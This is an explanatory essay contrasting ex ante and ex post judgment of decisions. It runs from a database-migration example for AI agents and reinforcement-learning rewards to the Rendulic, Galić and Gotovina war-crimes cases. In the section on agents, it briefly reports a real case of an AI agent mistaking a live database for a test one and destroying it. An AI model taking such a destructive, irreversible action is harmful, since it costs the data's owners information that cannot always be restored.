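# Judging AI decisions by the information available at the time or by their outcomes

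## Good decisions, good results and the difference between them

People who act under uncertainty can make a careful decision that ends badly or a careless one that ends well. Anyone who judges them afterwards has to choose between the information they had when they decided and the way things turned out. Courts, hospitals and armies have long faced this choice. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face it too, because they train and review systems that act with little human help.

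A simple example shows how much the two approaches can differ. Suppose an AI has to migrate a database from an old system to a new one. If it makes a backup first, which takes some time and storage, the job always nets 90 units of value, since the AI can restore the data if something goes wrong. If it skips the backup, the job nets 100 units in 99 cases out of 100. In the other case, the migration destroys the data and the owner loses 5,000 units.

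### Working out which choice is better

The usual way to compare such options is by their expected value. To find it, multiply the value of each possible result by its probability and add up the products:

- Backing up first: 1 × 90 = 90
- Going straight ahead: 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × (−5,000) = 99 − 50 = 49

Skipping the backup leaves the owner 41 units worse off per migration on average, but a person who looked only at results would rarely notice. In 99 migrations out of 100, skipping the backup brings in 10 units more than making one, so the backup looks like a waste of time. Even a fairly long record may not help. The probability of 100 migrations in a row without a loss is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so more than a third of the systems that skip the backup 100 times will end up with 10,000 units, against 9,000 for a system that made a backup every time.

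Philosophers and economists use a more general version of this sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act A as the sum, over every outcome o, of P(o given A) × U(o), where U(o) is the value of that outcome. In its worked example, a walker decides whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Taking it is worth 5 in any weather, so its expected utility is 5. Leaving it at home is worth 10 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one, so its expected utility is 0.4 × 10 = 4. The walker should therefore take the umbrella, even though there is a 40% chance of not needing it.

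Utility is different from money. The same entry retells an example from Daniel Bernoulli, who argued in 1738 that a rich man, but not a pauper, could reasonably pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of winning 20,000. The units in the database example likewise measure all the harm the loss does to the owner, so a firm that could not survive without its data should enter a figure well above the cost of rebuilding it.

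Choosing the option with the highest expected utility tends to produce good results over a long series of choices. That is part of the reason to use expected value when deciding on a migration, even though no single migration nets the expected 49 units. This argument is weaker for someone who faces a choice only once, and defenders of the rule then use a different one, which derives it from basic constraints on rational preferences. For a system that migrates databases every day, the long-run argument is already a good one.

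### Two standards of judgment

The ex ante standard judges a decision on the information available when it was made. By this standard, going straight ahead was a bad decision all 100 times, including the 99 that ended well. The ex post standard judges a decision on its outcome, so by that standard the same choice was right 99 times and disastrous once.

Both standards are in use. Under the Rendulic rule in the law of war, a court judges a commander on the situation as it appeared at the time. Machine learning developers often use outcomes instead, training systems with an outcome reward, a signal calculated from the final result of the system's actions.

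The ex ante standard sometimes favours the riskier option. If p is the probability that an unprotected migration destroys the data, the two options are equally good when 100 × (1 − p) − 5,000 × p = 90, which gives p = 1/510. The backup is the better choice only if the risk is higher than that. With a migration tool that fails once in 1,000 runs, going ahead without a backup has an expected value of 94.9 and is the better decision, even if the migration then destroys the data.

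Whether a decision was good depends on the odds, judged by the information available at the time. That information includes what the decision-maker knew and what it could and should have found out before acting. If a system assumed a risk of 1 in 1,000 when a log file it could easily have checked showed 1 in 100, its assumption does not justify the decision.

What the judge knows also matters. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, sort information into what only the actor knew at the time, what only the judge knows, and what both know. Usually only the judge knows the result. Baron and Hershey also quote the decision theorist Ward Edwards, who called a decision "a bet" and held that its quality depends on the stakes and the odds. To apply the ex ante standard, a judge has to set aside some of the most vivid facts in the case. A judge who fails to do so may show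 outcome bias, which means rating a decision by its result when the result adds nothing new about the decision.

### Four combinations

A decision can be good or bad, and so can its result, which gives four possible cases. Mark Otto, a retired government statistician, gives each a nickname in *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (2026), a column in the American Statistical Association's magazine, Amstat News. Some of the nicknames come from poker, such as "bad beat", which is a loss with a hand that the odds favoured. The database example, with the safer migration tool added, illustrates all four cases.

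| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Good decision | Backing up at a risk of 1 in 100, and netting 90 ("deserved win") | Going straight ahead at a risk of 1 in 1,000, and losing 5,000 ("bad beat") |
| Bad decision | Going straight ahead at a risk of 1 in 100, and netting 100 ("dumb luck") | Going straight ahead at a risk of 1 in 100, and losing 5,000 ("just deserts") |

Both cases in the right-hand column involve the same act and the same loss. Only the odds differ, and nobody could work them out from the loss of one database. To tell bad luck from the result of a bad decision, a reviewer needs to know what the system could have known about the risk.

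Otto thinks that dumb luck does the most damage, because people reward it before anyone notices that the process was flawed. The database example fits this. A loss of 5,000 units will probably prompt an investigation, but if a run of successful migrations without backups prompts any response, it will be a suggestion that others stop spending time on backups.

The phrase "good result" is somewhat ambiguous. Ninety units is a good result compared with losing the database, but a small loss compared with the 100 units the system would have earned without the backup. By the second comparison, the careful choice produces a "bad" result 99 times in 100. Anyone judging a decision by its outcome has to pick a benchmark, and that choice can determine the verdict.

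### Quality, blame and loss

People arguing about a decision that went wrong often treat three separate questions as one: whether the decision was good, whether the decision-maker was to blame, and who should bear the loss.

The quality of a decision depends on the options, the odds and the stakes, and expected value is one way to measure it. Assessing that quality is useful even when nobody wants to punish anyone, because it helps people judge whether to decide the same way next time.

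Blaming someone for a decision requires more than showing that the decision was bad. Suppose a manager hands the migration to a trainee on the trainee's first day, with no instructions, and the trainee goes ahead without making a backup. The decision was bad, because a competent engineer would have made one, but most people would blame the manager. Baron and Hershey separate blame from the quality of a decision for a similar reason. Someone who calls a driver "responsible" for an accident may be talking about how much punishment is appropriate, and can have a sensible view about that without thinking that severe damage made the driver's judgment any worse.

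The gap between making a bad decision and deserving blame for it is even wider with an AI system, because it may make no sense to blame software at all. But someone gave the software permission to change live data, and someone else decided how much testing it needed. Either of them may deserve blame for the software's bad decision.

Who bears the loss is a separate question, since somebody has to go without the 5,000 units even if everyone acted well. Tort law, the part of private law that covers wrongs such as careless injury, is largely about this question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* describes one of tort law's basic questions as "whose problem it is when things go wrong". In the leading English case on carelessness, a farmer knew that his hayrick might catch fire by itself. He tried to reduce the danger but made it worse, and the fire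 spread to a neighbour's cottages. The court accepted that he had done his best but still held him liable, because he had not taken the care that a reasonable person would have taken. He had to pay for his poor decision, although it is hard to find much moral fault in him.

The law sometimes compensates injured people without finding fault in anyone's decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts drivers, whose duty is not to injure others carelessly, with people who blast with dynamite, whose duty is not to injure others "full stop". A blaster who took every sensible precaution must still pay for the injuries the blasting causes. For personal injuries, New Zealand replaced lawsuits over carelessness with a public insurance scheme, so an injured person doesn't have to show that anyone decided badly.

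The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not careless, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive*. An injured person still has to show a defect. The directive covers the destruction of data, though a victim who can restore the data from a backup at no cost may have no loss to compensate. It protects only natural persons, and it excludes data that they use for professional purposes. If a defective AI system wiped a family's photo archive, the family could have a claim against its maker, but a company that lost its customer database would have to rely on its contract or on other law.

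### Agents, policies, rewards and episodes

The system in the database example is an AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, usually through software tools. The tools might let it run code, edit files or send messages. An agent can carry out the migration itself, whereas a chatbot that only answers questions leaves that to a person.

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on the subject, describes it as a loop. The agent receives a description of its current situation, called the state, and picks an action. One step later it receives a number, called the reward, and enters a new state. The designer uses the reward to specify what the agent should achieve. In one example, a robot that collects empty drink cans gets +1 for every can and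 −3 whenever its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it.

A policy is the agent's way of choosing actions. Datawhale's *Introduction to RL*, a set of study notes, defines it as roughly a mapping from the states the agent perceives to the actions it takes in them. "Always back up before a migration" and "back up only if the risk is above 1 in 510" are both policies. A policy can also involve chance, such as backing up seven times out of ten. Training changes the policy, so the agent acts differently the next time it meets a similar state.

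An episode is one complete run of a task, after which the next run starts afresh. For the database agent, an episode might start with the order to migrate, continue through some checks and commands, and end when the new database is either working or ruined. The reward could be zero at every step except the last, where it could be 90, 100 or −5,000.

In Sutton and Barto's account, the aim is to maximise the expected total of the rewards. This is an average over everything that could happen, so the aim belongs with the ex ante standard. But a single episode gives only one result. If the agent skips the backup, 99 episodes out of 100 end with a reward of 100, more than it could ever get by making the backup. Almost all the evidence that the policy is bad comes from the remaining episode, which a short training run may not include.

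### Why agents make the question pressing

Human professionals also skip backups, often without losing any data. An engineer who runs four risky migrations a year has about a two-in-three chance of going ten years without a loss. An AI agent can run far more migrations, because many copies of it can follow the same policy at once. If a company uses the go-ahead policy for 10,000 migrations, it should expect to destroy about 100 databases and net 490,000 units instead of 900,000. Most of its customers will be satisfied, and each of them will have good evidence from their own experience that the agent works.

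Some of what agents do cannot be undone. Casper and Mindermann (2026) write in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that agents, unlike earlier generative AI, act directly on their surroundings and on the systems they connect to, and that the use of agents rose sharply during 2025. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a software tool by an AI model) from late 2025 and early 2026. About 0.8% of them, or roughly 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The figure is approximate because Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the calls, and some of the actions may have been simulations.

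A small share of irreversible actions can account for most of the risk. When an agent can reverse a mistake, the bad result does little harm, and the reviewer's choice of standard matters less. For 10 units, the backup in the example makes an irreversible step reversible. In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, Antipov (2026) reported a real case of an agent that mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups saved only part of the data.

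Casper and Mindermann add that agents carry out long chains of actions that investigators may struggle to reconstruct afterwards. To apply the ex ante standard, a reviewer needs to know what information the agent had when it chose, and what it could have checked. The state of the database is much easier to establish. Unless someone has arranged to record the rest, a reviewer may judge by the result because there is little other evidence.

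## The Rendulic judgment of 1948

The Rendulic rule comes from a February 1948 judgment in which an American military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted Lothar Rendulic, a German army commander, of unlawfully devastating Finnmark, in the far north of Norway. He said he had expected a Soviet attack, which never came. The judges accepted that the danger had not existed, but they based the acquittal on how the situation had appeared to him at the time. This meant working out, more than three years after the event, what he had known and feared.

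Lawyers call the trial the Hostage case because most of it concerned the killing of hostages in south-eastern Europe. According to the official introduction, which Legal Tools hosts online, the tribunal sat on 117 days, admitted 1,703 exhibits and convicted eight of the ten defendants who stood trial to the end. Rendulic was one of the eight, and received twenty years in prison for other crimes.

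### The retreat through Finnmark

In *The Hostages Trial* (1949), the United Nations War Crimes Commission reprinted the judges' account of the facts. Rendulic took command of the 20th Mountain Army in Lapland in June 1944, when Finland was still Germany's ally. On 3 September Finland made a separate peace with the Soviet Union and gave the Germans fourteen days to leave, which was not enough time to get out. Two of the army's three corps were in central Finland and the third was on the Arctic coast, and 400 kilometres of almost impassable country separated them. The two corps in central Finland needed three months to fight their way out over about 1,000 kilometres of very poor roads. In mid-October the high command recalled the army's four best divisions to Germany, which cut its strength by about half.

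Soviet forces could follow by two or three land routes, or land troops behind the German lines. Rendulic knew they had the ships for a landing but much less about what they intended. Extreme cold and short days made air reconnaissance almost impossible.

*Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* (2023), by the legal scholar Nobuo Hayashi for the Lieber Institute, gives the later dates. Soviet troops entered Norway on 18 October and reached the town of Kirkenes on 25 October. On 28 October Hitler ordered Rendulic to devastate Finnmark and the neighbouring county of Troms, and Rendulic passed the order on the next day. His troops evacuated the people of Finnmark, except those who evaded them. They burned villages and isolated houses, wrecked ports and blew up roads and bridges. The judges called the destruction "as complete as an efficient army could do it". The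 Soviet troops took up defensive positions near the Tana River, in eastern Finnmark, and advanced no further.

### The charge and the arguments

The prosecutors charged Rendulic with the wanton destruction of property. Their indictment did not cite Article 23(g) of the Hague Regulations of 1907, but the case came to depend on it. The article forbids an army to destroy enemy property unless the destruction is "urgently required by the necessities of war".

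In their closing statement on 3 February 1948, the prosecutors dealt with Finnmark only briefly, as the last of Rendulic's alleged crimes, according to the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for NMT 7* (1948). Part of that passage concerned what he knew when he gave the order. The prosecutors said that none of his troops had seen a Russian for more than a week. They also said that the Soviet army had overstretched its supply lines and had too few troops in the area to invade Norway, and that Rendulic could have learned this from spies, prisoners and intercepted radio messages. They cited Ferdinand Jodl, one of Rendulic's corps commanders, who had testified that he would resign rather than carry out such an order again.

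Some of this looks doubtful now. According to Hayashi's dates, Soviet troops had reached Kirkenes only four days before Rendulic issued his order, and the two armies were still fighting near the Tana in early November.

Rendulic's lawyer, Dr Fritsch, replied on 6 February with a military case for burning houses as well as bridges. The main road crossed only a few small rivers, so a pursuer could soon repair the bridges. But a large force would struggle to follow in an Arctic winter without shelter, and remote settlements could shelter troops just as those on the road could. Fritsch also argued that nobody could tell whether the destruction had deterred the Soviet army. If it had, the calm that followed was partly a result of the decision and could hardly count as evidence against it.

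His central point in the Nuremberg Trials Project transcript was that the judges should assess military necessity by the conditions at the time, and "never from the point of the actual course of subsequent events". The judges took much the same view.

### The tribunal's reasoning

The judges' argument for acquitting Rendulic runs as follows:

1. The Hague Regulations bind commanders. Even the most urgent military necessity excuses a breach only where the Regulations themselves allow for it.
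2. Article 23(g) does allow for it. When a retreating army destroys property that would help the enemy, the exception may apply.
3. The tribunal does not have to decide whether the necessity really existed. It has to decide whether Rendulic acted "within the limits of honest judgment", given the conditions at the time.
4. A commander cannot be sure of the enemy's numbers, equipment, morale, leadership or intentions. Rendulic had to decide on what he knew and did not know about these, and on the state of his own army.
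5. The conditions, as they appeared to him, were enough for him to conclude honestly that urgent necessity justified the destruction.
6. He may have made a mistake, but he did not commit a crime.

Under the Rendulic rule, the judges considered whether Rendulic could have believed the destruction was necessary, rather than whether it was. They conceded that someone examining the facts in retrospect could well conclude that the destruction had been unnecessary, but they treated that conclusion as irrelevant to his guilt.

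The least supported part of the argument is the finding that the conditions were "sufficient". The judges listed many uncertainties, but they didn't say how likely a pursuit seemed, how much burning remote houses would slow it, or whether less destruction would have been enough. A judge would need some view on all of these to compare the options as in the database example. The losses would also need more attention, because the owner who pays for a backup benefits from it, whereas the people of Finnmark lost their homes to protect the army occupying their country.

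The judges may have needed less than that to acquit, because they were deciding on guilt. According to the Nuremberg Trials Project transcript, they stressed that the prosecution had to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. Their verdict therefore doesn't show that destroying Finnmark was a good decision.

The argument is also limited to rules that, like Article 23(g), make an exception for military necessity. The judges complained that the defendants treated military necessity as "a matter to be determined by them" and as a complete excuse. They held that the articles protecting the inhabitants of occupied territory contain no such exception, so a commander who breaks them is not excused by showing that he honestly thought it necessary.

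The tribunal convicted Rendulic on the three other counts, which covered the killing of civilians in reprisal, illegal orders and the mistreatment of civilian populations. His troops had also executed Italian officers at Split, in Croatia, for resisting the Germans after Italy's surrender. The judges called this an act of vengeance, since the danger had already passed. *The Acquittal of Rendulic for the destruction of Finnmark*, a page on the Fergus Murray Sculpture website, records that the authorities cut his sentence to ten years and released him in February 1951.

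### "Honestly" or "reasonably"

The judgment very probably said that Rendulic "could honestly conclude" that the destruction was necessary. The War Crimes Commission's text has "honestly", as does the Fergus Murray Sculpture page, which copies the passage from an online transcript of the judgment. The word also fits the rest of the passage, where the judges describe their question as one about "honest judgment". Some later accounts have "reasonably" instead, and Hayashi's article quotes the sentence both ways.

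A commander's conclusion is honest if he really believes it, and reasonable if the information available supports it. A general who sincerely expects an attack because he dismisses every report to the contrary holds an honest but unreasonable belief. Another general might have good reason to fear an attack but not actually fear one, and burn a province because his government wants it empty. He would fail a test of honesty, even if a reasonable commander could have given the same order.

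The judges' own test was somewhat mixed. They looked for conditions "sufficient" to support the belief, and earlier in the judgment they referred to a decision made after considering "all the factors and existing possibilities". Both phrases imply that sincerity was not enough. But holding that Rendulic *could* honestly conclude something is less than finding that he did. Later lawyers resolved part of the ambiguity with the reasonable commander test, under which a decision is judged by whether a competent commander could have made the same one.

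### Reports that a commander has not read

The same judges were much stricter with commanders who said they had not known about killings in the Balkans. They had telephone, telegraph, radio and courier services, and their units usually reported every day. The tribunal held that an army commander could not ordinarily deny knowledge of reports that had reached his headquarters, and that he had to ask for more if a report was plainly incomplete. In the extracts that the United Nations War Crimes Commission published, the judges call failing to learn what the reports said, or failing to ask for more, a "dereliction of duty" that a commander could not use in his own defence.

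The judges applied this to Walter Kuntze, who claimed he had never heard that German forces were putting Jews and Gypsies into camps in his area. Reports of this were addressed to him. The judges ruled that not knowing "that which he is obliged to know" did not give him immunity.

Kuntze's ignorance may have been genuine, but that would not have excused him. Under the judgment as a whole, then, a commander cannot rely on whatever he happened to believe. The two rulings are compatible, since Kuntze only had to read his reports, whereas Soviet intentions in the Arctic were hard to discover. But the judges examined Rendulic's sources much less closely than Kuntze's. They noted that air reconnaissance was almost impossible, but did not go through the prosecution's list of spies, prisoners and radio intercepts.

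### What the historians found

Hayashi and Carola Lingaas later brought together historians, lawyers and ethicists to re-examine the case in the book *Honest Errors?*. Its historians conclude that Rendulic feared an attack by land or sea and thought some destruction was necessary, but probably did not think it necessary to devastate the whole region or evacuate everyone by force. He and his senior officers cared most about getting the army out, and regarded the larger scheme as a distraction.

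According to Hayashi's summary for the Lieber Institute, Josef Terboven, who ran the civilian side of the German occupation, proposed the scheme. Norway's government in exile was likely to return if the Allies took the north, and removing the population would leave it with far fewer people to govern there. Rendulic at first refused to support even a voluntary evacuation. Terboven then took his proposal to Hitler, who approved it.

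The trial record partly supports this. In an excerpt from the Nuremberg Trials Project, a witness who considered the order a military necessity agreed that political reasons had also played a part, and said that the army had at first chosen a "minor" solution. In another excerpt from the project, a witness thought that a combined Soviet and Finnish attack that winter would have destroyed the army. A general who led a brigade west through Finnmark was more sceptical, testifying in the project's transcript that a pursuit with large forces was too difficult at that time of year. The fear of an attack may well have been real without explaining why the army had to burn everything.

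Fritsch also told the judges that Rendulic could not deny Hitler the right to decide what was militarily necessary. This admission is hard to reconcile with the acquittal. If Rendulic simply deferred to Hitler, he was following an order rather than making an honest mistake of his own, and the tribunal had rejected superior orders as a general defence.

The judges also treated the whole campaign as one decision. By the ex ante standard, they should have asked what Rendulic knew at each stage and in each area. Fritsch conceded that by the second half of November it was clear the Soviet army would not advance along the main road. He said the destruction in southern Finnmark went on because the German army still feared a landing there. The situation had changed, so what Rendulic knew in October could not justify everything his troops burned in December.

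The prosecutors gave the judges little help. Emily Crawford, another contributor to the book, found that they did not challenge serious inconsistencies in the testimony, including Rendulic's own. They also did not ask him why the destruction had not varied with the threat in each place, or press the evidence of political motives. Hayashi adds that they did not answer the charge of second-guessing. That seems a little harsh, since their closing statement addressed what Rendulic knew in October 1944.

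The evidence was also incomplete. According to the Lieber Institute article, two of the book's historians, Stian Bones and Gunnar D. Hatlehol, found that some of the Norwegian material was kept out of the case because Norway's local authorities, its government in exile and the American prosecutors had coordinated poorly.

### A sound rule from a doubtful acquittal

The legal basis of the acquittal was also thin. Sean Watts, who traced the rule's origins for the book, found it unclear what source in international law the judges had relied on for the ban on second-guessing. The judges referred in general terms to the customs and practices of civilised nations and warned against too much rigidity. Lord Wright, who chaired the United Nations War Crimes Commission, had similarly noted in November 1948 that the tribunal did not precisely cite precedents or principles for its ruling on hostages.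 His comment appears in his foreword to the eighth volume of the Commission's *Law Reports of Trials of War Criminals* (1949).

Hayashi thinks a sound legal rule can come out of a factually unsound case, and that this one would have emerged elsewhere if the tribunal had convicted Rendulic. The judges could have refused to use hindsight and still found that he had not honestly believed his actions were necessary. This seems right. The rule excludes hindsight because a commander cannot act on facts that nobody can yet know, and that is true even if Rendulic lied to the court.

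The rule would also have worked against Rendulic if the Soviet army had attacked. The devastation would have slowed the army down, and many people would have called his order far-sighted. But if he gave the order for political reasons, a lucky result would not have made his judgment any better.

Because the acquittal was doubtful, the case offers little guidance on applying the rule. Judges who set hindsight aside need other evidence, such as the orders, reports and maps that show what a commander knew on a given day. The tribunal relied largely on Rendulic's own account, and a dishonest commander could pass a test based on his own word. Hayashi suggests that this may be why the rule's exact content remains hard to state.

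In Watts's account, the rule became settled because states built it into treaties, national laws and military manuals. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) defines a military target partly by "the circumstances ruling at the time". When Canada, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom ratified it, they each declared that commanders have to base their decisions on the information available to them at the time. The Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, holds commanders responsible for crimes that they should have known about "owing to the circumstances at the time".

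These texts give the rule a much firmer basis than the tribunal did, though the rule is still named after Rendulic. Bill (2010) still put the word "rule" in quotation marks in the title *The Rendulic 'Rule'*.

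## The reasonable commander test

The judges acquitted Lothar Rendulic because he could honestly have thought it necessary to destroy Finnmark. Under the reasonable commander test, a judge now also asks whether a competent commander, in the same position and making reasonable use of the information available, could have decided the same way. In his article for the Lieber Institute, Hayashi writes that the law requires mistaken combat decisions to be "both subjectively honest and objectively reasonable".

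Under the reasonable commander test, two competent commanders may read the same reports and decide differently, and a judge should not condemn one just because the other chose better. A decision is unreasonable only if no competent commander could have made it.

### Honest belief and reasonable grounds

The test has two parts, honest belief and objective reasonableness, and a commander can pass either one and fail the other. Suppose a commander orders a strike on a warehouse where the enemy may be storing rockets. In the table, "good grounds" means that several recent, independent reports point to rockets. "Poor grounds" means that the only evidence of rockets is one informant's report from last year, and a photograph already in the commander's file contradicts it.

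| Case | Good faith alone | Reasonableness alone | Both limbs | Result alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good grounds, sincere belief, families inside | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Poor grounds, sincere belief, families inside | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Good grounds, no belief in them, families inside | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Poor grounds, sincere belief, rockets inside | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

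If the test required only good faith, commanders could escape blame by not looking at photographs that might count against a strike. A commander who was sure that the warehouse was full of families and wanted to kill them could pass if the test required only reasonableness.

Judging by the result alone amounts to strict liability, the rule under which even someone who uses explosives carefully has to pay for any damage they cause. The commander who did everything right would fail, and could have avoided failing only by not attacking, while the one who hit rockets by luck would pass.

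It is often easier to prove whether a commander acted reasonably than whether he was honest. Piątkowski (2013), in *The Rendulic Rule and the Law of Aerial Warfare*, discusses the German bombing of the Polish town of Wieluń on 1 September 1939, which some authors attribute to mistaken intelligence. Shortly before the attack, the Germans sent two aircraft to check the area one last time, but fog hid the town. The commander, Wolfram von Richthofen, let the dive bombers attack without knowing what the aircraft had found. Piątkowski thinks the attack was deliberate, but a judge could find it unreasonable without settling that question, because even if von Richthofen sincerely expected to find Polish troops in Wieluń, he had sent for information and then attacked without it.

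### Expected, anticipated, feasible

The First Additional Protocol, which contains most of the modern rules on attacks, never mentions a reasonable commander. Henderson and Reece explain in *Proportionality under International Humanitarian Law* (2018) that the phrase describes the standard for judging a decision. The duty falls on everyone who plans, decides on or carries out an attack, whatever their rank.

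Under the treaty, the lawfulness of an attack depends on what was expected beforehand. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack that "may be expected" to cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Gillard (2018), writing for the think tank Chatham House, counts harm as expected if it was reasonably foreseeable. So an attack that would foreseeably kill fifty civilians for a trivial gain is unlawful even if the bomb fails to explode, while one that does kill fifty may be lawful if nobody could have foreseen that they were there.

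The same reasoning covers harm that takes months to appear, such as disease after an attack cuts off a town's clean water. Henderson and Reece would count this harm if it was an expected consequence of the attack, however much later or farther away it occurred, but not if it was merely possible.

Judges do not always limit themselves to expected harm and expected advantage, as the treaty requires. In the Kupreškić case, judges at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia compared civilian damage with the military advantage "gained" by an attack. Read literally, that wording would make a failed attack unlawful because it failed. In the Prlić case, the trial judges weighed actual harm against expected advantage. They found that Bosnian Croat forces had caused "indisputable and substantial" damage to civilians by destroying the Old Bridge at Mostar, and that this damage was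 disproportionate to the military advantage expected.

Henderson and Reece criticise the Prlić ruling on other grounds. They think the judges counted effects that do not belong in the comparison, such as the distress of seeing the bridge fall. In their view, the judges also hardly weighed the bridge's military importance, although the judges had called it essential to the other side's army. The appeals judges later overturned this part of the verdict without ruling on proportionality.

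Article 57 requires people who plan an attack to do everything "feasible" to check that the target is military, and to take feasible steps to reduce harm to civilians. Several states have said they take "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances at the time. The attack must also be called off if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive, so a decision that was reasonable on Monday may be unreasonable by Wednesday if new reports have come in.

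States' declarations on ratifying the treaty differ in wording, and Piątkowski quotes two of them. Germany said that a decision has to be judged on all the information available to the person at the time, "and not on the basis of hindsight". The United Kingdom said that commanders have to rely on "their assessment of the information from all sources which is reasonably available". The German text is an instruction to judges, while the British one describes how commanders work. The British wording also combines the two limbs, because the assessment is the commander's own but the information includes whatever was reasonably available, whether or not the commander looked at it.

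### The formula in the Galić judgment

The best-known statement of the test comes from the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003). Galić commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo for almost two years, while they shelled the city and shot at its inhabitants. To decide whether an attack was disproportionate, the trial judges imagined a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position who made sensible use of whatever information there was. They asked whether that person "could have expected excessive civilian casualties".

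Read strictly, the Galić formula is harsher than the reasonable commander test. Suppose ten competent commanders look at the same plan, and six expect acceptable casualties while four expect excessive ones. The attack passes the reasonable commander test because a competent commander could have approved it, but it fails the Galić formula because a reasonable person could have expected excessive casualties. The same judges were more lenient on a related question. They held that where it was doubtful whether a victim was a civilian, the prosecution must show that a reasonable person could not have believed the victim was a combatant.

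Lawyers do not seem to give much weight to the difference between the Galić formula and the Rendulic rule. Nasu (2025), in *The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict*, cites the formula in support of the rule. The difference matters only in borderline cases, but courts most need a test in those cases.

The ICTY judges in Galić still considered results. They defined the crime of attacking civilians to require that civilians died or were seriously injured, so a commander who attacks civilians and misses has not committed this particular crime. They also said that a result could be evidence of the attacker's intent. Some attacks are so disproportionate that a court may infer that civilians were the real target, though it has to decide this case by case.

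### Where the shells landed in Knin

The case of Ante Gotovina, a Croatian general, was the hardest test of that kind of inference. In August 1995 the Croatian army retook the Krajina region from Serb forces and shelled four towns there. It fired at least 900 shells and rockets at Knin, the largest target, in about a day and a half. In 2011 an ICTY trial chamber convicted Gotovina and Mladen Markač of taking part in a plan to drive out the Serb civilians. The ICTY (2012) reversed all of their convictions on appeal by three votes to two.

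The trial judges had based much of their reasoning on how far shells landed from targets they considered legitimate. They accepted that the gunners had aimed at such a target if a shell landed within 200 metres of it, and treated shells that landed further away as evidence of an unlawful attack.

Three witnesses had given evidence on how accurate the guns were:

- Harry Konings, an artillery expert, described errors of up to 55 metres in range from causes inside the gun, and of 18 to 60 metres for each outside factor, such as wind. His figures were for a different gun firing over 14.5 kilometres, and he said that errors grow with distance. The guns that shelled Knin were 25 to 27 kilometres away.
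- Marko Rajčić, who had been Gotovina's artillery chief, put the error at 70 to 75 metres in distance for the guns the Croatians used.
- Andrew Leslie, an officer who was in Knin at the time, said that landing within 400 metres of the target was acceptable for a first shot.

None of them had suggested 200 metres, and the trial judges did not explain how they arrived at it. They also applied it to all four towns, although the firing distances differed by as much as eight kilometres, and for one town they had not established which weapons the army had used. According to the ICTY's *Judgement Summary*, the appeals judges all agreed that this was a mistake.

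A rough calculation shows how much depended on the missing number. Suppose that half the shells land within m metres of the point the gunners aim at, and that the misses follow a bell curve in every direction. The share that lands more than d metres away is then 2^−(d/m)². For 900 shells, all aimed at lawful targets, the expected numbers are:

| Half the shells land within | Beyond 200 m | Beyond 300 m | Beyond 700 m |
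|---|---|---|---|
| 75 m | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 m | 56 | 2 | 0 |
| 150 m | 262 | 56 | 0 |
| 200 m | 450 | 190 | 0.2 |

The trial judges had found that at least 50 shells landed 300 to 700 metres from any identified target in Knin. If the guns were accurate enough to put half their shells within 100 metres, about two should have landed that far away, and 50 would be strong evidence that the gunners were not aiming at military targets. But if half the shells fell within 150 metres, about 56 would have landed that far away even if the gunners had aimed only at military targets. Nobody had told the court which figure was right, so the 50 shells could support either a conviction or an acquittal.

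A wrong wind estimate shifts a whole salvo, so the formula is wrong to treat misses as independent. The trial judges also knew the exact landing points of only some of the shells. SENSE, a news agency that covered the tribunal, reported that twelve military experts had defended Gotovina on the grounds that only 4% of the shells had missed military targets. But that percentage is reassuring only if the untraceable shells hit military targets, and many of the traced shells had hit civilian areas.

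### What the judges made of the evidence

The appeals judges disagreed about what was left of the case without the 200-metre rule. The majority thought the guns might have been less accurate than the trial judges assumed, and noted that lawful targets were scattered across Knin. Gotovina's lawyers said that only 13 impacts would count against him if the margin were 400 metres, and the prosecution did not rebut this. The majority added that the most distant impacts might have come from fire at moving military vehicles.

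Judge Carmel Agius, who dissented, thought this gave the army the benefit of the doubt without limit. He pointed to a shell that landed about 700 metres from the nearest target, near a cemetery, and to others that landed about 450 metres away from one, near a hospital. He also found the majority inconsistent, because they cited a direct hit on a police car as a sign that the gunners could have been aiming at vehicles, yet accepted that the same gunners might miss fixed targets by hundreds of metres. The hit on the car is weak evidence for either side, since one hit among 900 shells may have been luck.

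The other evidence against Gotovina concerned the decision itself. On 2 August 1995, he ordered his artillery to support the attack by, among other things, "putting the towns" under fire. At a planning meeting, he had said that his forces could destroy Knin "in its entirety in a few hours". The order could mean shelling known military targets inside the towns, and the remark could have been a boast about firepower. The trial judges had found the order ambiguous and relied on the craters to interpret it. The majority did not think the evidence proved guilt beyond reasonable doubt without the craters.

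The Cambridge International Law Journal's *The ICTY Appeals Judgement in Prosecutor v Gotovina and Markač* reports the objection that the majority dropped the evidence about impacts instead of examining it afresh. The objection seems right. A shell that landed 700 metres from any target is still informative even if a 200-metre limit lacks support, and the order and the remark might have looked different alongside a careful estimate of the guns' accuracy. But the prosecution had to prove its case, and it had not supplied the figures needed for such an estimate. As in Rendulic's case, the acquittal doesn't show that the decision was good.

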